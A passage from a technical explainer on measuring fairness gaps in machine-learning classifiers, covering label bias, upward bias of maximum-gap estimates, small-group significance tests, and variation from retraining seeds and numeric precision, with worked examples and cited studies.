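| ACSIncome, California | Unstable-DP | 0.0817 | 0.0011 |
| Adult | Robust-Base | 0.1716 | 0.0753 |
| Adult | Robust-DP | 0.0043 | 0.3233 |
| Adult | Unstable-DP | 0.1424 | 0.0211 |

On the California data, Robust-DP passes on demographic parity but fails on true positives, while Unstable-DP does the reverse. The same happens on Adult, with a much greater contrast. A regulator choosing between the two models would therefore pick a different one depending on the measure used.

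Pitsiorlas and colleagues use "EO" in the last column to mean equal opportunity, and they don't report false positive gaps. Robust-DP still exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the equalized odds distance, because the larger gap is at least 0.0613 on the California data. We don't know whether Unstable-DP would stay within that limit.

Comparing Robust-DP with Robust-Base suggests why the two distances disagree. On Adult, the constraint nearly eliminated the parity distance, but the true positive gap rose from 0.0753 to 0.3233. The derivation predicts something like this because men have the higher base rate, so a model can equalize selection rates only by accepting women more readily than men with the same label, at least on a weighted average of the two labels. The table gives absolute gaps, so it doesn't confirm that the large gap favours women, though the opposite would be surprising. Each result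 also comes from a single trained model, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

### When the labels are biased

Both error rates are calculated against the recorded labels, so mistakes in those labels can distort the equalized odds measurement or even reverse it. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use labels.

Return to the case in which the records wrongly list 50 of group B's 150 qualified people as unqualified. Assume that group A's records are correct, and compare three classifiers:

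| Classifier | Distance by the records | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly those recorded as qualified | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accepts exactly those who are qualified | 0.17 | 0 |
| The original example | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The classifier that copies the records has a measured equalized odds distance of 0, even though it rejects 50 of group B's 150 qualified people and none of group A's, a true positive gap of 0.33. The classifier that gets everyone right has a measured distance of 0.17, because 50 of the 300 people in group B whom the records mark as unqualified are in fact qualified, and accepting them counts as a false positive. Choosing the classifier with the smaller measured distance would therefore select the copier. Demographic parity distance ranks the two correctly in this example, at 0.25 for the copier and 0.125 for the classifier that makes no mistakes.

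The original classifier is harder to judge. It accepted 30 of the 300 people in group B recorded as unqualified, and we don't know how many of those 30 are among the 50 recorded wrongly. If none are, the true positive rate in group B is 60/150 = 0.40, and the real gap is 0.40. If all 30 are, the rate is 90/150 = 0.60, and the real gap is 0.20, as measured.

As in the second case, if the recording errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the people still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of all qualified people, so the measured true positive rate is about right. Equal opportunity can then be measured despite the bias, although the false positive rate can't be measured reliably. But this assumption is hard to justify when the classifier learned from the same records. If a prejudiced manager marked down certain applicants, the model also learned to mark down people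 like them, which brings the real situation closer to the first case.

So label bias is a serious objection to error-rate measures, especially where labels are somebody's judgment, but it also applies when the label is an event. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't directly count how many good borrowers it turned away. Sometimes the decision changes the outcome. If a court supervises a defendant because a tool flagged him, and the supervision prevents a new offence, the flag counts as a false positive in the records. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 observation by Coston and others that adjusting a model for fairness on recorded outcomes can do harm in such settings.

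### A requirement or a diagnosis

Hardt and colleagues argue for requiring equal error rates across groups, while others want only to measure the differences. Equalized odds permits the perfect classifier, so it gets easier to satisfy as predictions improve. Requiring it also shifts the burden of bad predictions from borrowers to the bank. Without the requirement, a bank that predicts repayment poorly for group B can turn away many of that group's good borrowers. With it, the bank must either predict better for group B or predict worse for group A. Both cost the bank money, so it has a reason to collect better data.

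The incentive is real, but the bank may choose a cheaper way to reduce the distance. In the example, the employer could reject a random quarter of the 300 people it accepts from group A, 60 of them qualified and 15 unqualified. The true positive rate in group A then falls from 0.80 to 0.60, equal to group B's, and the false positive rate falls to 0.15. The equalized odds distance drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and the parity distance from 0.275 to 0.15, but nobody in group B is better off.

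Another argument against a requirement is that error rates can differ even when a classifier treats everyone with the same prospects alike. Take 200 applicants from each group and suppose the scores are accurate, so that 90 of every 100 people with a score of 0.9 are qualified:

- In group A, 100 people have a score of 0.9 and 100 have a score of 0.1.
- In group B, 100 people have a score of 0.6 and 100 have a score of 0.4.

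Both groups have 100 qualified people, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts 100 people from each. But the true positive rate is 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.40. The equalized odds distance is therefore 0.30, even though both groups have the same threshold and a score means the same thing in each. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and others that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier can't both have accurate scores in each group and satisfy equalized odds.

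People who favour a requirement can reply that the gap of 0.30 is what they care about, because the bank knows less about group B and qualified people in that group bear the consequences. The disagreement, which no calculation can settle, is over whether the bank owes them better predictions or only an honest use of the information it has.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that situations with different causes, which might call for different ideas of fairness, can produce identical statistics on labels, groups and predictions, so no test based only on those statistics can distinguish them. If group B's lower true positive rate comes from too little training data, more data would help. If it comes from a feature that is less informative for the group's members, a better feature would help. If it comes from biased records, a constraint on error rates could make the problem worse. That is a strong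 reason to find out why a gap exists before requiring anyone to close it. The case for requiring this is stronger once someone has checked the labels and the decision-maker could realistically obtain better data on the group it predicts badly.

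## Sampling error and the largest gap among many groups

The formulas for both distances compare two groups, but race and age usually have more categories, and combining attributes multiplies them. Five racial groups and eight age bands make 40 combinations. There are several ways to summarize so many rates in one number, and they give different answers. Take 1,000 applicants in four groups:

| Group | Members | Accepted | Selection rate |
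|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 80 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 |

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest rate | 0.50 − 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Largest departure from the plain average of the rates | 0.35 − 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Largest departure from the overall selection rate | 0.451 − 0.15 | 0.301 |
| Mean pairwise difference | (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.20) / 6 | 0.183 |

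The first measure, which Fairlearn uses, is the demographic parity distance between the two groups that differ most. It is a maximum over groups.

The second and third compare each group with an average, so their results depend on which average is used. The four rates average 35%, but the classifier accepts 45.1% of all applicants because the larger groups have higher rates. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) lets the auditor choose how much weight each group gets. Whatever the weights, the largest departure from the average is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and at most the full gap.

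Adding a group can easily lower the mean pairwise difference. A fifth group with a selection rate of 0.40 lowers it from 0.183 to 0.15, although nobody in group 4 is better off. The largest-minus-smallest gap stays at 0.35.

For equalized odds, we do the same calculation for each label class, finding the largest gap between any two groups, and then take the larger of the two gaps. If the groups' true positive rates run from 0.60 to 0.85 and their false positive rates from 0.10 to 0.22, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.12, and the equalized odds distance is 0.25. The two gaps may come from different pairs of groups.

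### Why an estimated maximum is too high

All these rates come from a sample, and a different 1,000 applicants would give slightly different ones. Suppose a group's true rate, meaning its rate in the whole population, is $p$, and the sample contains $n$ of its members. The observed rate typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, its standard error. For $p = 0.30$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is about 0.046.

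Sampling errors average out in an observed rate, which is too high in some samples and too low in others, but they don't average out in the gap between two groups' rates. Suppose two groups have the same true rate. The observed difference between them is positive about as often as it is negative, and its average is zero. But the gap is the absolute value of that difference, which is never negative, so its average is above zero.

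This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that for a convex function $f$ (one whose graph curves upward or is straight), the average of $f(X)$ is at least $f$ of the average of $X$. The absolute value is convex, and so is the maximum of several numbers. With observed rates $Y_k$ and true rates $\mu_k$, this gives

$$E\left[\max_k Y_k - \min_k Y_k\right] \geq \max_k \mu_k - \min_k \mu_k.$$

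The highest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate of the group whose true rate is highest, so on average it is at least that group's true rate. Likewise, the lowest observed rate is on average at most the lowest true rate. The largest observed gap is therefore, on average, at least as large as the largest true gap.

The effect can be large. The next table gives the average gap between the largest and smallest observed rates when every group has a true rate of 0.30, so the true gap is zero. The figures use the normal approximation.

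| Members per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A classifier that treats ten groups of 100 identically will show an average gap of 0.14 between the highest and lowest groups. If someone then picks out those two groups and runs an ordinary two-group significance test, the difference will be "significant" more than half the time, because the test assumes the pair was chosen in advance.

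Sampling error inflates equalized odds distance more than demographic parity distance, because equalized odds distance is the larger of two gaps, in true positive rate and false positive rate, and each rate is estimated from only part of the group. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, half of them qualified, and the classifier's underlying rate of positive predictions is 0.30 for qualified and unqualified people in both groups. Both true distances are then zero, but the measured parity distance is 0.05 on average and the measured equalized odds distance is 0.10.

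The bias nearly disappears when the true differences are large compared with the sampling error. In the original example of 1,000 applicants in two groups, the parity distance was 0.275 and the standard error of the difference was about 0.029. The difference would almost never change sign in another sample, so taking its absolute value adds almost no bias.

### A correction for the variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary measures: the largest rate minus the smallest, the largest divided by the smallest, the largest departure from the average, the mean departure from the average, the variance of the rates, and the generalized entropy index, which economists use for inequality. They proved that some of these are biased upward, and in their simulations all six were too high on average. For the simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly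 into between 5 and 150 groups, spaced the groups' true rates evenly up to 0.9, and drew 1,000 samples for each setting.

The bias grew with the number of groups, because dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups makes each group smaller. This can mislead a team that compares attributes. If a model's accuracy varies equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, the measured disparity will usually be larger for language, and the team might work on the wrong problem.

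The variance is the one measure of the six with a simple formula for the bias. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate and there are $K$ groups, then

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the last term from the observed variance. For ten groups of 100 that all have a true rate of 0.30, the observed variance averages 0.0021, all of it sampling error, and subtracting 0.0021 leaves zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. They set negative results to zero.

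A corrected estimate still needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in, say, 95% of samples. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

The bootstrap fails here because it adds the sampling error a second time. The observed rates are already more spread out than the true rates, and each resample scatters them further. In a resample, the error variance of a group's rate is

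$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k},$$

which is nearly double the original $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)/n_k$. Subtracting the original amount from each resample therefore removes only about half the error. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the full amount.

Lum and colleagues tested this on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

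| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated all the groups alike, the ordinary interval never once included the truth.

They then trained a classifier on Adult and measured how its rates varied across race, age and the 40 combinations of the two. Some of these groups are tiny. The oldest age band makes up 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of the true positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, which looks like strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

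The uncorrected result is weak evidence that the model treats the groups unequally, because observed rates almost always differ a little, so their variance is almost always above zero. The corrected result shows only that this test set is too small to tell whether the model treats the groups equally.

The main limitation is that the correction applies to the variance, but most papers report the largest gap. The variance is also hard to interpret. For the four groups above, it is 0.022. Its square root, 0.15, is easier to explain to an applicant because it is a typical departure from the average.

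### When the smallest group sets the maximum

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early-warning systems, which colleges use to predict whether new students will finish their program, so that advisers can contact those predicted not to. They trained a model on records from a public college in Ontario and tested it on 42,138 students. The positive prediction is success, so the true positive rate is the share of successful students whom the model predicted to succeed.

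That rate was 0.966 for women and 0.931 for men, a gap of 0.035. It was 0.667 for a third group of 42 students, which combines people with non-binary identities, people who declined to answer and people with missing data. Including this group, which makes up one thousandth of the test data, raises the largest gap to 0.299, more than eight times as large.

The rate is based on fewer than 42 people because it includes only successful students. The group's published rates imply that there were 18 such students, of whom the model identified 12. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.43 to 0.88, so the gap between this group and women could be anything from about 0.09 to 0.54.

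The gap is probably not just noise. If the group's true rate were 0.931, like the men's, a result of 12 or fewer out of 18 would happen about once in 1,000 samples. This is good evidence that the model does worse for these students, but it gives very little indication of how much worse.

Small counts also make comparisons between methods unreliable. McConvey and colleagues applied six fairness adjustments to the model's predictions, and three of them raised the group's rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student out of 18. A fourth raised it to 1.000, with a bootstrap interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The interval has no width because every resample of 18 successes is also 18 successes. But if the true rate were 0.85, the model would still get all 18 right about 5% of the time.

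Many researchers drop small groups for these reasons. A maximum that depends on six misclassified students is a poor basis for choosing between models, and it may be very different on the next test set. The objection is that the excluded people are often the ones a fairness audit should protect. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving them out may marginalize them further. In the Ontario data, leaving them out would have hidden the worst result. Merging small groups has a similar drawback. The college had already merged several kinds of students into "unknown gender", so nobody can tell whether the model fails all of them or only some.

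It is better to keep small groups and report each rate with its count and interval. McConvey and colleagues do roughly this, and advise caution about any group with fewer than 100 members. Authors who need a single number can report the maximum gap with and without groups below a minimum size, as long as they set that size before seeing the results.

Kearns and others proposed another approach in 2018, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This stops small groups from dominating, but it shrinks their gaps too much. A gap of 0.30 for 42 of 42,138 students becomes 0.0003, which is below any plausible tolerance.

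More data would show whether the largest gap is real or due to sampling error, but the amount needed grows with the number of groups, and ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when groups are equally common, any test that reliably tells whether the largest departure is zero or at least $\epsilon$ needs a sample proportional to the number of groups divided by $\epsilon^2$.

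One proposal is to replace the maximum with the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, which here means the average gap among the worst-treated share of groups, such as the worst quarter. The sample needed to test it grows only with the square root of the number of groups. But averaging can hide one badly treated group. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted groups have the same selection rate and the last is 0.30 lower. The largest departure from the average is 0.297, but the average over the worst 25 groups is only about 0.015. The measure suits an auditor looking for widespread problems, but is a poor choice for finding a single group like the 42 students.

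### Testing one group at a time

Auditors often call a model unfair if its gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.1, whatever the size of the group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace this limit with a significance test that compares each group with everyone outside it:

1. Count the people accepted and rejected inside the group, and those accepted and rejected outside it.
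2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the difference in selection rates and its standard error. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This is called a Wald interval.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian calculation instead. Start by treating every possible set of four proportions as equally likely, then update this with the observed counts. Draw many sets of proportions from the result, calculate the difference in selection rates for each, and take the middle 95%.
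4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

In the four-group example, group 2 has 120 people accepted and 180 rejected, so the Wald interval applies. Its selection rate is 0.073 below everyone else's, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.140 below. Group 4 has only three people accepted, so the test uses the Bayesian calculation, which gives an interval from about 0.09 to 0.41 below. The test reports a violation for both groups. The evidence is stronger for group 4, which has 20 people, than for group 2, which has 300, because group 4's selection rate is much lower.

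Some groups are too small for the test to find a violation, whatever the classifier decides for their members. If the classifier rejects half of all applicants, the test finds a violation in a group of ten only when at least nine are rejected. If it rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size all of them must be rejected.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and Adult datasets. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, but the test never found a violation. For one large group in Adult, the gap was below the limit but statistically significant.

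With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a statistically significant gap may not matter in practice. An auditor who cares about gaps above 0.05 should test whether the gap exceeds 0.05, rather than whether it differs from zero. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, an audit of 40 groups that the model treats identically will flag about two of them on average.

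The method extends to equal opportunity by counting only people with a positive true label, and to other measures that change smoothly with the counts. The largest gap does not change smoothly, because it has a kink wherever two groups tie for the highest or lowest rate, and in a perfectly fair model all the groups tie.

### Testing all groups together

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test all the groups at once and then look for the ones responsible. Their method doesn't assume any particular distribution for the data:

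1. Choose a target rate, such as the selection rate of the whole population.
2. Give each of the $n$ people in the test data a weight of $1/n$.
3. Change the weights as little as possible so that every group's weighted rate equals the target. "As little as possible" means making the product of the weights, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, as large as it can be.
4. Calculate $-2\sum_i \log(n p_i)$. This is zero if the weights didn't have to change, and grows the more they did.
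5. Compare the result with a chi-square distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. If a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time in a fair model, conclude that the model is unfair to at least one group.

In the example, moving group 4's acceptance rate from 0.15 to the overall rate of 0.451 requires giving each of its three accepted members far more weight than each of its 17 rejected members, which adds a lot to the total.

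To find the groups responsible, they run the test on each group separately and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$. It flags the group with that p-value and all groups before it in the order. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so it flags two groups. Four separate tests at the 5% level would have flagged three.

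In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 people and up to ten groups, the method's 95% regions contained the true values about 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for a bootstrap. A simplified version was slightly less accurate with many groups but much faster. For 4,000 people in ten groups, the full version took about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. But the smallest groups in these simulations had about 200 members, so the results don't show how the method would perform on 42 students.

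The simulations also used a known target, whereas in practice the target is usually an estimate. Estimating it can matter even in large samples, although Tang and colleagues state that it does not. On COMPAS, they report a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the rearrest rate of flagged Black defendants minus that of flagged white defendants, but they treat the white rate as exact. In ProPublica's file, 1,369 of 2,174 flagged Black defendants and 505 of 854 flagged white defendants were rearrested. An ordinary interval that allows for error in both rates runs from about 0.00 to 0.08 and just includes zero.

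When the target is the overall rate, the test instead rejects too rarely. If the groups make up the whole population, their departures from the overall rate must balance out, so the chi-square distribution should have one fewer degree of freedom. With two groups, the test would wrongly reject a fair model about 1.4% of the time instead of 5%, and would miss more unfair ones.

A more basic problem is that they call a model "certified" as fair if the test doesn't reject it. Even a model with a large gap can then pass if the test uses very little data. Showing that a gap is small requires an upper limit on it. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, calculate such a limit for two groups as part of training, and it gets tighter as the groups get larger.

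### What an interval for one model covers

For the original 1,000 applicants, the 95% interval for the parity distance of 0.275 runs from 0.22 to 0.33. The true positive gap of 0.20 has a much wider interval, 0.09 to 0.31, because group B has only 100 qualified applicants. Both intervals describe how much the result could differ if the same model and threshold had been tested on other people from the same population.

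Confidence intervals don't apply to a different population, such as applicants in another state or ten years later. They also don't account for wrong labels. The classifier that copied the biased hiring records had a measured equalized odds distance of 0 and a true distance of 0.33. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval around 0 without correcting the error.

An interval for the gap is also misleading if someone used the test data to choose the model. If they chose the model with the smallest measured gap out of 50, that gap is probably small partly by chance, so an interval calculated as if the model were the only candidate will tend to be too low.

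Finally, these intervals hold the model fixed. McConvey and colleagues say so explicitly about theirs, which leave out any variation from retraining.

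## How much the gap changes when a model is trained again

Training a model again with a different seed can change its gap, and this variation is in addition to the sampling error in the test data. A bank that audits the one model it uses needs only a confidence interval for that model's gap. A researcher who claims that one training method is fairer than another must account for both sources of variation, because anyone else who uses the method will get a different model.

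The two sources of error add up. Let $D$ be the measured difference between two groups' rates, with its sign. Then

$$D = \delta + T + S,$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference over all the models the method could produce, $T$ is this model's departure from that average, and $S$ is the sampling error in the test data. $S$ averages zero for every model, so the variance of $D$ is the variance of $T$ plus the variance of $S$.

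In the example of 1,000 applicants, the difference in selection rates had a standard error of 0.029. Suppose retraining also changes the difference, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The combined standard deviation is then 0.049. Testing on ten times as many applicants would reduce the standard error to 0.009, but the combined standard deviation would still be 0.041.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language model training, found that accuracy varied between training runs by roughly twice the usual error bar from sampling. The study did not examine fairness, but it compares training a model again to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

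### Equal accuracy, different gaps

When retraining changes decisions near the threshold, the changes can cancel in the overall accuracy without canceling in the gap. Suppose two retrained versions of the example classifier each change ten decisions about qualified applicants:

| Model | Qualified accepted, A | Qualified accepted, B | Accuracy | Equalized odds distance | Demographic parity distance |
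|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| Retrained, version 1 | 235 of 300 | 65 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.133 | 0.254 |
| Retrained, version 2 | 245 of 300 | 55 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.267 | 0.296 |

All three models get 810 decisions right, but version 2 has twice the equalized odds distance of version 1. Most of the change comes from group B, where one decision changes the true positive rate by 0.01, compared with 0.003 in group A. The demographic parity distance changes less because its denominators include everyone in each group.

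### The order of the training data

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, by Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues, is an early systematic study of this variation. They trained small neural networks to predict income in California and kept the training and test sets fixed throughout. Each network made 300 passes, called epochs, through the training data, in a new order each time.

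They trained 50 networks with both the starting weights and the data order varied, 50 with only the weights varied, and 50 with only the order varied. They measured unfairness as the mean of the true positive and false positive gaps.

When both the starting weights and the data order changed between runs, the gap varied widely, while the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, varied much less. Changing only the data order produced about as much spread in the gap, but changing only the starting weights produced far less. The spread also persisted under three methods designed to reduce unfairness.

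The order of the training data also affected how the gap changed during training far more than the starting weights did. Between epochs 100 and 300, the gap kept rising and falling even though accuracy had already settled. These changes had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same data order but different starting weights, compared with 0.04 between runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. The results were similar for predicting employment and for recognizing smiles in photographs.

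Ganesh and colleagues attribute this instability to small groups. High-income women were the smallest of the four groups formed by sex and label. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice that of any other group.

The most recent training examples affect the gap most. The researchers took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained each for one more epoch on the same sequence of examples. The models' gaps became similar, whatever their earlier training. The researchers reduced the gap about as well as some dedicated fairness methods by ending that last epoch with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. A ratio of one to three widened the gap, with little effect on overall performance. A dishonest developer could therefore widen a gap by reordering the training examples, without changing any of them.

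The finding also suggests a way to measure the spread with less computation. If the gap depends mainly on the latest data order, it should vary about as much across the epochs of one long run as across the final models of many runs. The researchers compared 200 runs with epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two sets of gaps was only 0.07, and a test found no significant difference (p = 0.71). Checking 50 epochs of one run takes about a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs.

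This is a useful shortcut for small networks trained for many epochs, which are common in fairness research. It doesn't work for a model trained for only one epoch, and it can't show how the gap would change with different training data.

### People whose decisions depend on the run

Retraining can leave the gap almost unchanged and still change the decisions many people receive, if about as many people in each group gain a favorable decision as lose one. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by training 101 models on new samples drawn from the training data and testing them all on the same people. Drawing new samples disturbs training more than changing the seed does.

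Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models predict 0 and $B_1$ predict 1, it is

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

When all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. When they split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, no better than a coin toss.

With random forests, about half of the COMPAS defendants in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the prediction was essentially arbitrary. Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

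Cooper and colleagues conclude that, once this arbitrariness is taken into account, most of the usual datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. This seriously challenges papers that report an improvement over a single unfair baseline. But a court or a bank normally uses one model, and its gap may be far from the average gap of 101 models. Cooper and colleagues propose taking a majority vote of the models and making no prediction when the vote is close. This improves consistency, but somebody still has to decide the cases left without a prediction.

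### Six seeds in speech recognition

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compared variation between seeds with the effect of a design choice, the level of audio compression. They further trained Granite-Speech-2B, an existing speech-to-text model, on 460 hours of English recordings. They used six seeds at the model's usual compression level and also tried four other levels.

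Their gaps are in word error rate, the number of transcription errors divided by the words spoken. Their main measure, the normalized gap, is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, divided by the overall rate. Its values aren't comparable with demographic parity or equalized odds distances.

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group. That rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, while the 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Comparing these widths understates how much more the rate varied from retraining than from sampling, because six values from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval spans 3.9 standard errors. The standard deviation from retraining was therefore about four times the standard error from sampling.

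One experiment combined each of three seeds with each of three compression levels to compare their effects. The seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the normalized gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For gender and age, the seed explained only 9.4% and 4.9%, and compression explained most of the rest. The gap may therefore be unstable for one attribute but stable for another in the same models.

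A developer who checks only validation accuracy would miss this instability. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, overall error rates differed by only 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst on this one.

When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval for the ratio of the highest to the lowest group error rate became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Most of this variation between seeds reflected runs that were worse overall. Adjusting for overall error rate left only 4% of the variance between seeds, compared with 81% for the normalized gap between ethnic groups.

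With 960 hours of more varied training data, the seed mattered less. The standard deviation from changing the seed exceeded that from compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 of 30 with 460 hours. We don't know whether the quantity or the variety of the data was responsible. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the spread in the ethnicity gap had grown by 37% between 100 and 460 hours of similar recordings. Training for three epochs instead of one also increased the spread.

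### Methods that barely vary

Some methods give nearly the same gap each time they are trained. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues ran their fairness method with five seeds on the same data split in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021). The ratio of selection rates ranged from 0.917 to 0.931, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The sum of the true positive and false positive differences had a standard deviation of 0.005, but each difference may have varied more than that, because the sum is signed and changes in the two can cancel. The paper's text gives the dataset as Adult, but its table gives MEPS, a medical dataset.

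McConvey and colleagues found even less variation when they reran one of their adjustments to the college's early-warning system with 20 random seeds. The group rates were identical in every run, except for tiny changes among students of unknown age, the smallest group. But they never retrained the model that produced the original predictions.

A model that is stable across seeds can also change when it is trained on a different sample. Standard logistic regression usually has a single best solution, so a new seed makes almost no difference. Yet when Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on different samples of the COMPAS training data, the models split almost evenly on whether one defendant would reoffend.

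### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on how much the gap varies between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs, the same for both methods. If each method has only one run, their gaps must differ by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$$

to exceed what two runs of the same method would usually produce. To detect a true difference of $d$ in 80% of experiments, at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

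$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. These formulas reproduce the estimates that Ginjala and colleagues give for 460 hours of training data:

| Measure of the gap in word error rate | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference that two single runs must exceed | Seeds per method to detect a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
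| Gender, highest rate / lowest rate | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Ethnicity, highest rate / lowest rate | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Accent, highest rate / lowest rate | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated the standard deviation from six runs. If the results are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so when the estimate is five seeds, the true number could be anywhere from two to 30. With 960 hours of training data, the same ethnicity comparison needed only one seed, so researchers have to estimate the variation for their own setting.

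The same calculation works for classifiers. If the equalized odds distance has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two methods takes seven runs of each, and detecting 0.01 takes 63. With a standard deviation of 0.005, like the one Du and colleagues report for their measure, four runs of each are enough to detect a difference of 0.01. Five runs may therefore be too few for methods whose results vary more between runs.

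### The same model with different arithmetic

The gap can change even if nobody retrains the model. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change the decision if a score is close enough to the threshold. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested how much this matters for audits of income, employment, mortgage and hospital readmission predictions. A model passed an audit if its gap was at most 0.05.

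The first test changed the arithmetic but not the stored model. In a 4-billion-parameter language model, switching to a common, faster arithmetic format changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. No pass-fail verdict changed in the main analysis, but in an analysis that weighted people to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above 0.05.

They then tried settings that companies use to run models more cheaply, which can also round the model's weights or use different software. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the logistic regressions and the small neural networks, these settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose 95% sampling interval contained the limit of 0.05, and none of the other 43. For a second language model, with 24 billion parameters, they changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the limit, and none of the other 15.

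Zhang and Chu divided the 60 verdicts this way only after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule in advance for the second language model. The pattern also has an exception at a different threshold, where one gap fell from 0.074 to 0.046 and passed, although its original interval, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the limit.

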